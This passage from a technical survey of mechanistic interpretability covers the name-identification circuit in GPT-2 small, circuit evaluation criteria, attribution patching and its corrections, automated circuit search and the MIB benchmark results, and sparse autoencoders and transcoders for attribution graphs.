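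The second pattern is typical of an induction head. To check both patterns outside the task, the team ran the model on strings of 100 random tokens, with each string repeated once. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 were among the three heads that attended most to the earlier copy of the current token. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 were among the five that attended most to the token after that copy, and both were among the 20 heads that contributed most to predicting that token.

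Path patching into the induction heads' keys at "went" showed that the induction heads rely on previous-token heads 2.2 and 4.11. These two heads also had the highest previous-token scores on the random strings.

On ordinary text, an induction head at the second "John" would help predict "went" as the next token. In this circuit, the output of the same heads points to the first "John". To test this, Wang and colleagues took the outputs of the induction and duplicate-token heads from sentences with an altered position signal and patched them into the original run. This reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Changing the repeated name but not its position produced less than 8% of the drop from patching the S-inhibition heads. The induction and duplicate-token heads therefore supply the position signal. The token signal presumably comes from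 the second "John" itself, which the S-inhibition heads attend to directly.

The evidence is weaker for some other members of these classes. Heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 influence the S-inhibition heads' keys, but their attention is less focused, and 0.10 did not behave as a duplicate-token head on random strings. The team also did not have time to check the weights to confirm that duplicate-token heads detect matching tokens and copy positions, and they did not work out how an induction head's output comes to carry a position.

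### The backup name movers

Since every class had several members, Wang and colleagues wondered whether they had missed any name movers. When they removed the three they had found, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They then repeated the first round of path patching on the model without those heads, and other heads now had large direct effects on the logits. Head 10.7, which had opposed the right answer, even supported it slightly.

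They chose the eight strongest heads that did not belong to another class, using an arbitrary cut-off of 2% in effect size, and called them backup name movers. These heads behave differently from one another in the intact model. Four resemble weak name movers. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to both names and copy both, 11.2 attends more to the first "John", and 9.7 attends to the second. The label therefore describes what the heads contribute after an ablation rather than a shared mechanism.

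### Why two heads oppose the right answer

Wang and colleagues speculated that the negative name movers help the model hedge, because a confident wrong prediction incurs a large loss in training. In *Copy Suppression* (2023), McDougall, Conmy and colleagues studied head 10.7 on ordinary web text and found a more specific function. In a text that begins "All's fair in love and", earlier layers tend to predict "love" again because it has already appeared. Head 10.7 attends to the earlier "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". On the name task, the name movers make "Mary" the leading prediction, and "Mary" appears earlier in the text, so the head suppresses it even though "Mary" is the correct answer.

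To test this account using the model's weights, McDougall and colleagues calculated what the head would write if it attended to each token in GPT-2's vocabulary. For 84.7% of tokens, the token itself was among the ten the head suppressed most. They also gave the head a query that represented a strong prediction of one token and compared the head's attention scores for keys from every token. In 95.7% of cases, the key from the same token had the highest score.

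They then removed everything from the head except copy suppression. At each position, they kept the head's output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was most strongly predicting. From each output, they kept only the part that lowered the logit of that same token. The reduced head preserved 76.9% of the original's effect on the model's predictions across the web text, measured by KL divergence.

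That figure depends on the measure and on what the reduced head keeps from the original. Measured by absolute changes in loss, the reduced head preserved only 45% of the effect, and it still used the original head's attention weights on the tokens it kept. When McDougall and colleagues instead recomputed the attention from the predicted tokens alone, they recovered 25% of the effect. Adding related words and a fitted scale and offset for each token raised this to 61%. Copy suppression is well supported as the head's main function, but it doesn't fully explain which tokens the head attends to.

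Copy suppression also explains part of the compensation for missing name movers. Without them, the model predicts "Mary" less strongly, so the negative heads have less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues found that the two negative heads accounted for 39% of the total change in all later heads' direct effects after the ablation. The backup heads instead attend more to a name when the name movers are no longer there to copy it.

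The backup heads must respond largely to directions in the residual stream other than the one that raises the logit of "Mary". When McDougall and colleagues removed that direction from the change that reached the backup heads' queries, most of the heads responded much as before. Nobody has identified the other directions. Ahmad and colleagues found further evidence that the queries matter. Among ten later heads, those whose query weights aligned better with the output of name movers 9.6 and 9.9 responded more strongly to changes in those two heads (a rank correlation of 0.82). Alignment through the keys or values showed no such relationship.

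Negative head 10.7 also affects the other negative head, 11.10. Ahmad and colleagues found that 11.10 responded irregularly as they weakened the name movers' signal. When they also controlled 10.7, the response of 11.10 became almost linear. McDougall and colleagues had already seen the same dependence between the heads when testing on web text. Once 10.7 has suppressed a prediction, 11.10 suppresses it less, so removing 10.7 makes 11.10 suppress more.

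### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for judging a circuit. Let $M$ be the full model, $C$ the circuit, and $F(C)$ the average logit difference when they mean-ablate every head outside the circuit. One of them, faithfulness, requires the gap $|F(M) - F(C)|$ to be small. The gap for the 26-head circuit was 0.46, so it recovered 87% of the model's logit difference.

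A circuit can be faithful and still omit heads that the model uses. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits, $C_1$ and $C_2$, and either is enough for the right answer. $C_1$ alone is then perfectly faithful. The omission only appears after removing $C_1$ from both sides of the comparison, because the circuit then has nothing left, while the model still has $C_2$. A circuit is complete if it continues to match the model whatever part of it is removed. For every subset $K$ of the circuit's heads,

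$$\text{incompleteness}(K) = |F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small.

The circuit has too many subsets to test, so the team sampled them in three ways. Removing random subsets or whole classes of heads gave small scores. The team then searched greedily for damaging subsets, at each step drawing ten heads at random and removing the one with the largest effect. The highest score from this search was 3.09, almost as large as the model's original logit difference. One of the damaging subsets contained name movers 9.6 and 9.9, induction heads 5.5 and 5.8, and previous-token head 2.2. The subsets mixed heads from different classes, and Wang and colleagues could not tell from them what the circuit was missing.

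Minimality requires every head to earn its place. For each head $v$, there must be a set $K$ of other heads in the circuit such that removing $v$ as well as $K$ makes a clear difference:

$$\text{minimality}(v, K) = |F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|.$$

Without the other three S-inhibition heads, for example, the circuit had a logit difference of 0.92, and removing head 7.9 as well lowered it to 0.24. Every head changed the circuit's logit difference by at least 1% of the model's for some $K$. Some heads only just met this standard. Backup head 9.0 changed the logit difference by 0.04, and only after the team had removed all the name movers and negative heads.

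A smaller circuit shows why faithfulness is not enough. The team built a naive version with 13 heads, leaving out the backups, the negative heads and the three less focused heads. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than that of the 26-head circuit. Leaving out the negative heads probably helped, since removing them from the larger circuit raised its logit difference to 4.07. But when the team removed random subsets or whole classes of heads from both the naive circuit and the model, the circuit lost much more of its performance. Under the greedy search, the two circuits had similarly large incompleteness scores, so the extra heads made the circuit more robust to ordinary knockouts but did not make it complete. Later researchers have also criticised how such scores are computed.

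### Prompts that repeat both names

If the model rules out John because his name is repeated, repeating Mary's name should cause errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the two clauses. Extra text might itself cause errors, so as a control they inserted the same sentence about John.

| Prompt | Logit difference | Probability of "Mary" | "John" ahead of "Mary" |
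|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | 0.49 | 0.7% |
| Extra sentence about Mary | 1.23 | 0.36 | 23.4% |
| Extra sentence about John | 3.64 | 0.59 | 0.4% |

The control rules out the extra sentence as the cause and supports the claim that repetition matters. It is weaker evidence that these particular heads are responsible, because someone could have thought of the same test without looking inside the model. The model also still preferred "Mary" in more than three quarters of cases, although both names now occurred twice. On these prompts, the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", and the original analysis does not explain how the model then chooses between the names. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) says that other circuits have had only limited tests on prompts outside the format used to find them.

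### Later work on the circuit

*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) revisits the task by tracing sparse-autoencoder features instead of whole heads. The results agree closely with the circuit of heads, but they also show that the model processes "Mary and John" and "John and Mary" somewhat differently, a difference that averaging over both orders hides.

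*Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) looks for the smallest set of heads for which swapping last-token activations between prompts is enough to control the answer. At a threshold of 0.9 on the paper's scale, the smallest set in GPT-2 small is three of the four S-inhibition heads. No single head scores above 0.073 and no pair above 0.466. These heads probably matter more than the name movers in this test because they influence all the heads that could copy a name, including the backups. The number of heads needed also varies between models with the same architecture. At a stricter threshold of 0.95, GPT-2 small needs four heads, while five models that Stanford researchers trained from different random starting points need only two or three.

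Wang and colleagues briefly examined GPT-2 medium and again found a few heads with strong direct effects on the logits, but not all of these heads attended to the names. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) compares six models by removing a small subspace of the residual stream at the repeated name, at the last token, or at both. It scores the choice of name on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. In GPT-2 small, removing the subspace at the repeated name lowered the score to 0.52, as expected if the deciding information passes through that position. In the other five models, among them LLaMA-3.1 and Gemma-2, the same removal left scores of 0.76 to 0.88, and the score approached chance only when both subspaces were removed. Removing a larger subspace at the repeated name alone brought the score close to chance in three of those five models, but not in GPT-2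 large or LLaMA-3.1.

### An audit of the model's failures

A circuit that explains how GPT-2 small gets the right answer may not explain its errors. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) looked for sparse-autoencoder features that distinguish the model's failures from its successes. They generated 300 prompts with eight possible objects and recorded the activations of 24,576 features from the residual stream entering layer 8, averaged over the last three tokens. The model succeeded on 79.7% of the prompts.

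This is not comparable with Wang and colleagues' 99.3%, for which "Mary" only had to score above "John". Moghadasi and Ghaderi required the model's first generated word to be the right name, so they counted "the" as a failure even if "Mary" scored well above "John".

One feature had an average activation of 10.28 on failed prompts and 0.18 on successful ones. Its automatically generated label related it to encryption and security keys. It was active almost only on the 45 prompts in which John gave someone "the keys". The model failed on 42 of those and on only 19 of the other 255. These results suggest, but do not establish, that the model treated door keys as cryptographic keys and that this disrupted its choice of name.

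Moghadasi and Ghaderi ran three checks, and none supported that explanation. Removing the feature from the residual stream lowered accuracy on the "keys" prompts from 6.7% to 4.4%, but accuracy should have risen if the explanation were right. A simple classifier predicted failure as well from the raw residual stream as from the top 100 features (0.929 against 0.927, where 0.5 is chance). Finally, they generated the prompts again with different random seeds. Across five sets, the model's failure rate on the "keys" prompts ranged from 75% to 93%, but the feature was the strongest correlate of failure in only one.

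The word "keys" therefore has a real effect, but its cause is unknown. The ablation covered only one feature at one layer, so several features together or an earlier layer could still be responsible. The scoring rule also makes it unclear how many of these failures involve the circuit. Comparing the logits of the two names on the "keys" prompts would separate the cases where the model chooses the wrong person from those where it doesn't produce a name.

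### The missing MLP layers

The circuit diagram contains only attention heads, but Wang and colleagues left all twelve MLP layers intact in their circuit tests. The 87% therefore measures how well the 26 heads and the MLPs perform together.

When they ablated the MLP layers separately, only the first made a large difference, reversing the model's preference from "Mary" to "John". They regard this layer as an extension of the embedding. McDougall and colleagues found support for this view on web text. When they deleted the original embedding from the residual stream after the first MLP layer, the model's loss fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044. Later layers apparently get the tokens' identities from the first MLP's output instead.

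The other eleven MLP layers are harder to explain. Ablating any one of them changes little, but ablating all eleven gives a logit difference of −1.1. Some of that damage may come from replacing so much of the network at once. The layers may also share work that the circuit depends on, such as converting one head's output into a form that a later head can use. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* reports that, even after further training on the name task, no MLP layer except the first has a significant effect, but it also tested the layers individually and so could have missed anything that several of them do together.

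## Fast approximations and automated circuit search

Activation patching takes one run of the model for each component and prompt pair. That is affordable for the 156 nodes of GPT-2 small, but there are far more edges than nodes. Number the layers from 0 to 11. Layer $l$ can receive input from the embedding and from the 13 components (12 heads and an MLP) of each earlier layer, which makes $1 + 13l$ possible senders. Each of its 12 heads has separate query, key and value inputs, and its MLP also reads from the 12 heads of the same layer. The final residual stream reads from all 157 senders. The number of edges is therefore

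$$\sum_{l=0}^{11}\big[36(1+13l) + (13+13l)\big] + 157 = 31{,}320 + 1{,}014 + 157 = 32{,}491.$$

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports the same total for GPT-2 small and 179,749 edges for the 24-layer Qwen2.5-0.5B. Patching every edge on 1,000 prompt pairs would take about 32 million runs of GPT-2 small, or 180 million runs of Qwen.

### Attribution patching

Nanda (2023), in *Attribution Patching*, proposed estimating all these effects from gradients. Let $M(a)$ be the metric as a function of one activation, with everything else in the run left to follow from it. If the activation is $a_o$ on the original prompt and $a_c$ on the counterfactual, the swap changes it by $\delta = a_c - a_o$. A first-order Taylor expansion gives

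$$M(a_o + \delta) - M(a_o) \approx \nabla M(a_o) \cdot \delta .$$

The left side is the exact noising effect, which requires a separate run for each component. The right side requires only three passes for all components together. One forward pass on each of the two prompts gives every $\delta$, and one backward pass from the metric gives every gradient.

Edge attribution patching (EAP), from Syed, Rager and Conmy's *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applies the idea to edges. An edge from $u$ to $v$ adds $u$'s output to $v$'s input, so its score is the change in $u$'s output multiplied by the gradient at $v$'s input. Zhang and Wang scored all 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small over 100 examples in 1.6 seconds on one GPU.

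The estimate is accurate only if the metric responds roughly linearly to the swap. Suppose a name mover can attend to "Mary" or to "John", and an earlier head sets the lead $s$ of Mary's attention score over John's. The weight on "Mary" is then $\sigma(s) = 1/(1 + e^{-s})$. Let the logit difference be $4\sigma(s)$, with $s = 6$ on the original prompt and $s = -2$ on the counterfactual. The swap lowers the weight from 0.998 to 0.119 and the logit difference from 3.99 to 0.48, so the true effect is −3.51. But at $s = 6$ the weight is so close to 1 that a small change in the score hardly alters it. The gradient of the logit difference there is 0.0099, and multiplying it by the change in $s$, −8, gives an estimate of −0.08, which makes the earlier head look irrelevant even though it largely determines the answer.

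In this example, the analyst could instead take the gradient on the counterfactual run, which gives 3.36 for the reverse swap. But this would fail for any head whose effect is saturated on that run.

### Averaging the gradient along the path

Integrated gradients deal with saturation by moving the activation from $a_o$ to $a_c$ in steps and averaging the gradient along the way:

$$M(a_c) - M(a_o) = \delta \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla M(a_o + t\delta)\, dt .$$

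For a single activation, this is exact if the steps are small enough. In the example, the gradient averages 0.444 over five evenly spaced points ($s$ = 5.2, 3.6, 2.0, 0.4 and −1.2), which gives an estimate of −3.55.

Treating every head separately in this way is slow. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so ten steps per head take 10,240 backward passes per prompt, and Zhang and Wang estimate about 25 GPU-days for one task. EAP-IG, the version that circuit researchers use, avoids this by moving many activations together. Mueller and colleagues describe two variants. EAP-IG-inputs moves the input embeddings from their values on one prompt to their values on the other, usually in five steps, and the later activations change as a result. EAP-IG-activations moves the activations directly and needs that many steps for each layer.

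Zhang and Wang point out that when everything moves together, the score for an edge mixes that edge's own effect with its interactions with other edges. EAP-IG is therefore not simply a more accurate estimate of exact patching.

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) kept the single gradient but fixed two faults that make it miss important components. To handle saturated attention, their variant, AtP\*, recomputes the softmax when a query or key changes and uses the gradient only for the steps after it. A component's direct and indirect effects can also have opposite signs and nearly cancel in the gradient, so AtP\* repeats the backward pass with the gradient blocked at different layers. The team uses the estimates to filter components before exact patching, and gives a way to bound the probability that the filter has missed an important one.

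### A second-order correction

Zhang and Wang start from the next term of the Taylor expansion. If $\hat\Delta$ is the attribution patching estimate and $\Delta$ the exact effect, then

$$\Delta - \hat\Delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta + \Phi(\delta), \qquad |\Phi(\delta)| \le \tfrac{1}{6} L_3 \lVert\delta\rVert^3 .$$

$H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the metric, and $L_3$ is an upper bound on how fast $H$ changes along the path. Most of the error came from how later layers respond to the swap, and little came from the component's own activation function. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times the local curvature in three model families, and the two were almost uncorrelated. A correction based on local curvature made the estimates much worse.

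The second-order term does not require computing $H$ in full. A second backward pass gives the product $H\delta$, which is all the formula needs, and the whole procedure takes a little under three times as long as ordinary attribution patching. The same term gives a reliability score,

$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^\top H \delta|}{2\,|\hat\Delta|},$$

which is the size of the correction relative to the estimate. In the name-mover example, the correction is −0.31 and the estimate −0.08, so $\tilde R$ is about 4, a clear warning. But the corrected estimate, −0.39, is still far from the truth, because the curve bends sharply further along the path. Zhang and Wang therefore also divide the swap into $K$ smaller steps and correct each one, which reduces the bound on the error in proportion to $1/K^2$.

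| Method | Estimated effect in the example |
|---|---|
| Exact patching | −3.51 |
| Attribution patching | −0.08 |
| Integrated gradients, five steps | −3.55 |
| Second-order correction, one step | −0.39 |
| Second-order correction, five steps | −3.68 |

They recommend a procedure called Screen–Flag–Fix:

1. Run attribution patching on every component.
2. Flag the components whose reliability score exceeds a threshold between 0.1 and 0.3.
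3. Correct only the flagged components.

On the name task in GPT-2 small, a threshold of 0.1 kept 97% of the improvement with 28% of the computation. But the reliability score contains the one-step correction, so an analyst who has computed the score for every component can apply that correction with no extra computation. Selection saves computation mainly when the flagged components then get several steps. The score also produces many false positives. In a sample of heads and neurons from Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that wrong.

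The next table gives the average error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
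| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

The correction works well for names in GPT-2 small and Llama but barely helps with facts, where the error stays around half the range even after five steps. In Pythia-410M, a single step overshoots and doubles the error. Some of the remaining error may not come from curvature. Integrated gradients applied to each Pythia head separately should approach the exact effect as the number of steps increases, but their error was 17.3% with 10 steps and 18.5% with 35.

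One such error affects head 4.11 in GPT-2 small, which Wang and colleagues identified as one of the two previous-token heads in the name circuit (Zhang and Wang label it a duplicate-token head). Exact patching gives the head an effect of 0.765 and ranks it 7th of 144. Attribution patching gives 0.174 and ranks it 27th, low enough for a search to leave it out of the circuit. The one-step correction raises the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th.

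Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, correct the estimates without second derivatives. On a single prompt, the errors of many components tend to have the same sign, so the team patches a small representative sample exactly and adds the median error to every estimate they did not check. They use the rest of the computing budget for exact patching of the components with the largest estimates. For neurons in Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time only for exact patching of the neurons with the largest estimates. The method also helped in Qwen3-32B, where they measured about 1% of the neurons.

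The sample used to compute the correction has to be representative. Using the median error from the components with the largest estimates made the results worse in eight of nine settings. Corrections learned on earlier prompts can also fail to transfer. They cut the error in average effects by at least 75% for factual recall, but raised it by 52% for the name task in Qwen2.5-7B.

### Searching for the subgraph

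Scores for single edges do not yet make a circuit. ACDC, the program introduced in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* in 2023, builds one by removing edges from the full graph:

1. Start at the output and visit the nodes in order back towards the input.
2. Take one edge into the current node and replace what it carries with its value on the counterfactual prompt. Edges removed earlier stay replaced.
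3. Compare the model's output probabilities with those of the intact model, using KL divergence. If the divergence has grown by less than a chosen threshold, leave the edge out. Otherwise restore it.
4. Repeat for every edge into the node, then move to the next node.

Each test requires a run of the model and depends on the earlier removals. The search is greedy and never reconsiders a removal, so the order of the tests can affect the result. If two heads are redundant, ACDC removes the one it tests first and keeps the other.

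Ranking is much faster. The analyst scores every edge once, using a method such as EAP or EAP-IG, and keeps the top-ranked edges up to the chosen circuit size. Ranking by signed score selects edges that support the right answer, while ranking by absolute value also selects edges that oppose it. The top edges may not form connected paths, so some implementations start at the output and repeatedly add the best edge that leads into the circuit built so far. If the scores measure the effect of removing each edge alone, both redundant heads score close to zero, and ranking can leave both out.

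The third approach learns which edges to keep. Each edge $e$ gets a mask value $m_e$ between 0 and 1, and carries the mixture $m_e x_o + (1 - m_e)x_c$ of its original and counterfactual values. Gradient descent then minimises

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{full model} \,\Vert\, \text{masked model}) + \lambda \sum_e m_e .$$

The first term keeps the output close to the full model's, and the second pushes masks towards zero. After training, the analyst keeps the edges with high mask values. Because all the masks change together, the method can detect that removing both redundant heads does harm, but the penalty is still lower when only one is kept. Li and Janson's version, uniform gradient sampling, needs so much memory that Mueller and colleagues could run it only on their smaller models.

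Researchers first compared such methods by checking whether they recovered circuits that people had found by hand. By that standard, *IBCircuit* (2026), which uses a different kind of learned selection, beat ACDC on the name task but did worse on a task where the model must name a later year. However, circuits found by hand are a doubtful reference. The 26-head name circuit failed its own completeness test, so a program that finds an extra head could be right. According to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), there is no established way to obtain provably correct circuits for real transformers.

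### The circuit track of MIB

Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, MIB, therefore scores a circuit mainly by how well it reproduces the model's behaviour. It has four tasks: the name task, addition and subtraction of numbers with up to two digits, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object described in the prompt, and school science questions, split into an easy and a hard set. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. Not every pairing of model and task makes sense, since GPT-2 small, for example, answers only 6% of the colour questions correctly.

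Let $m$ be the difference between the logits of the original and counterfactual answers, $\mathcal N$ the full model, $\mathcal C$ the circuit with every other edge set to its counterfactual value, and $\varnothing$ the model with all edges replaced. The normalised faithfulness is

$$f(\mathcal C) = \frac{m(\mathcal C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\mathcal N) - m(\varnothing)} .$$

As with the patching effect, a score of 0 means the circuit recovers nothing, and 1 means it matches the full model. The score can exceed 1 if the circuit omits components that make the right answer less likely.

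Rather than judge one circuit, MIB asks for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. If $\mathcal C_k$ contains a proportion $k$ of the edges, the two summary scores are

$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(\mathcal C_k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(\mathcal C_k)|\,dk .$$

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher for circuits that do the task well, while the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is lower for circuits that behave like the model, including its mistakes. Methods with $f = 1.5$ and $f = 0.5$ at every circuit size would both have a CMD of 0.5, but their CPRs would be 1.5 and 0.5, respectively.

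Both integrals run over the proportion of edges, so circuits with fewer than 1% of the edges make up only a hundredth of the range. A good score is therefore weak evidence that a method finds good circuits small enough to study by hand.

The table gives CMD for some of the methods, all using counterfactual replacement. A dash means that the method was too expensive to run.

| Method | GPT-2 small, names | Qwen, names | Qwen, colours | Llama, easy science |
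|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | – |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Attribution patching of nodes | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| Learned masks | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | – |

EAP-IG-inputs did best on average on both summary scores. Circuits made of whole nodes did poorly, probably because including a node means including all its outgoing edges, so the circuit cannot be as sparse. Using mean ablation instead of counterfactual values raised EAP's score on GPT-2 small from 0.03 to 0.29. Mueller and colleagues expected this because the evaluation itself uses counterfactual replacement.

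Oddly, exact edge patching was the best method on the name task in GPT-2 small but was far behind EAP-IG on the same task in Qwen. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons. Exact edge patching is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples than the other methods. It also measures each edge alone, which may not predict what happens when many edges are replaced together. They note, however, that learned masks consider many edges together and still did not perform best.

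Zhang and Wang's results suggest that the shortage of examples is the more likely reason. Their five-step correction also estimates the effect of each edge alone, yet it scored 0.018 for the name task in Qwen on MIB's public test set, so separate effects can evidently rank the edges well if the estimates are good. The correction beat both EAP and EAP-IG-inputs on both scores in five of six settings without Llama. The exception was the name task in Gemma-2 2B.

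Mueller and colleagues also trained a transformer to use a known circuit for the name task, so they could check the edges directly. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, EAP-IG-activations scored 0.81, random edges 0.44 and exact patching 0.28.

### The 2025 shared task and later results

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* reports that three teams entered eight methods in the competition's circuit track. Each team built on existing ideas in a different way.

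Philipp Mondorf's team combined methods in three ways. One averaged the scores from EAP and the two EAP-IG variants, another used EAP-IG-inputs scores as the starting point for learned masks, and a hybrid averaged all four sets of scores. The hybrid had the highest CPR of any method on the name task in GPT-2 small (2.43, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG-inputs).

Yaniv Nikankin's team changed how edges are selected once they have scores. The same edge could help on some examples and hurt on others, so they resampled the training data and discarded edges whose scores didn't keep a consistent sign. They then reserved a fixed share of the circuit for the strongest positive edges, filled the rest by absolute value, and chose the final set by integer programming instead of greedily. This matched or slightly improved on the best CMD in several settings, but it did worse on the colour questions in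 Llama, with a CMD of 0.45 against 0.09 for plain EAP.

Nicolò Brunello's team scored whole paths from the embedding to the logits. Their method had a CMD of 0.02 on the name task in GPT-2 small but 0.57 in Qwen, close to the score for random edges. The organisers found no clear winner because the best method depended on the metric. They did not compare running times.

Several papers from 2026 report MIB scores from their own runs. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tested RelP, which replaces ordinary gradients with modified propagation rules, on Llama 3.1. RelP had the best CMD on three tasks and the second best on the other two. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) reports scores comparable to those of EAP and EAP-IG.

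*Slaying the Hydra* (2026) shows that the two summary scores can rank methods in opposite orders. It compares its own method, which accounts for interactions between components, with MAttr on twelve pairs of model and task. MAttr had the higher CPR, mostly because its circuits overshot the full model. Its average CMD works out at about 0.92, compared with 0.24 for the new method, so its circuits behave much less like the model.

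### From a ranked subgraph to an explanation

Running a search now takes little effort. *CircuitKIT* (2026), for example, puts thirteen discovery algorithms and six diagnostics in one software library. But the analyst still supplies the prompts, the counterfactuals and the metric. The search returns only scored components and connections, and keeping just 1% of GPT-2 small's edges still leaves about 325.

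Such a list might include the edge from head 8.6 to the query input of head 9.9. A high score indicates that this connection matters for the choice of name, but it doesn't show what information passes along it. Wang and colleagues based their experiments on the signals between these heads on hypotheses about what the heads might be doing, and none of these search algorithms produces such hypotheses.

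## Feature extraction and attribution graphs

The edge from head 8.6 to head 9.9 in GPT-2 small carries a vector of 768 numbers. To interpret that vector, analysts try to split it into features, directions in activation space that each represent one concept. They can then draw a circuit whose nodes are features instead of heads and MLP layers.

### Superposition

Single neurons, like attention heads, often respond to several unrelated things. The likely reason, according to *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), is that a model has to represent many more concepts than it has neurons. It can do this by giving the concepts overlapping directions, an arrangement called superposition.

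Suppose an activation with only two entries has to represent three concepts, and each concept adds its own vector when it is present.

| Concept | Entry 1 | Entry 2 |
|---|---|---|
| French text | 1 | 0 |
| Legal text | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Computer code | −0.5 | −0.87 |

The first entry changes with all three concepts, so no single label fits it. A later layer can still read each concept by taking the dot product with that concept's vector and replacing negative results with 0. If the text is only French, the three readings are 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. If the text is a French contract, the activation is (0.5, 0.87) and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so both concepts are read at half strength. Superposition therefore works well only if few concepts are present at once, and methods for undoing it rely on the same assumption.

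### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an auxiliary network with one hidden layer, which researchers train to rebuild an activation $h$ from a few active units:

$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}} .$$

Each entry of $z$ is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that feature's direction. The function $f$ keeps the strengths from going below zero. The hidden layer is much wider than the activation, often by a factor of 32 or more, so there is room for a separate unit for each concept. A common training objective is

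$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 .$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second adds up the feature strengths, which pushes most of them to zero but also makes the rest slightly too weak. If an activation consists of one feature direction of length 1 at strength 1, rebuilding it at strength $t$ gives a loss of $(1-t)^2 + \lambda t$. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the loss is lowest at $t = 0.9$. Some SAEs avoid this weakening by keeping only the $k$ strongest features on each token, which makes the second term unnecessary.

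Training doesn't label the feature directions it produces. To label a feature, researchers run the model over a large collection of text and read passages on which the feature was active to different degrees. They also check which output tokens the feature makes more or less likely. A person or a language model then writes a short description. For example, Hanna and colleagues show a feature that seems to be active at the end of plural subjects.

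In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) generally found people's feature labels more reliable than automatic ones, but people made mistakes too. When the team checked features against every two-digit addition problem, they found they had mislabelled several features from text examples alone. Few other subjects allow such a complete check, so labels for vaguer concepts such as refusal probably contain more errors.

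### Circuits of features

Samuel Marks and colleagues built sparse feature circuits, whose nodes are SAE features from different layers. A feature's weight is the change in the model's performance when its strength is set to zero, counting every route to the output. An edge's weight is the direct effect of one feature on another. Measuring these effects exactly would take a separate run for each active feature, so they estimated the effects with gradients. Their test sentences for subject-verb agreement became a benchmark. In one pair, "The athlete that the managers like" should continue with "does", and "The athletes that the managers like" with "do".

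The MLP layers make the edges hard to calculate. If one SAE feature comes before an MLP and another comes after it, the first feature's effect on the second depends on how thousands of neurons respond to everything else in the input. A transcoder removes this difficulty by replacing the MLP. It has the same form as an SAE, but researchers train it to predict the MLP's output from its input. Each transcoder feature therefore has one vector that determines which inputs activate it and another that determines what it adds to the residual stream.

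### Building an attribution graph

Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic used transcoders to trace how a model produces a single token on a single prompt. They developed the method on an 18-layer model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku. For example, they traced how the 18-layer model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG".

They first train a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If $x^{l}$ is the residual stream that layer $l$ reads and $y^{l}$ is the output of its MLP, then

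$$a^{l} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{l}\, x^{l}), \qquad \hat y^{l} = \sum_{l' \le l} W_{\text{dec}}^{\,l' \to l}\, a^{l'} .$$

JumpReLU keeps a value that exceeds a threshold and sets any other value to 0. The training objective is

$$\sum_{l} \lVert \hat y^{l} - y^{l} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{l,\,i} \tanh\!\big(c\, \lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^{l} \rVert\, a_i^{l}\big),$$

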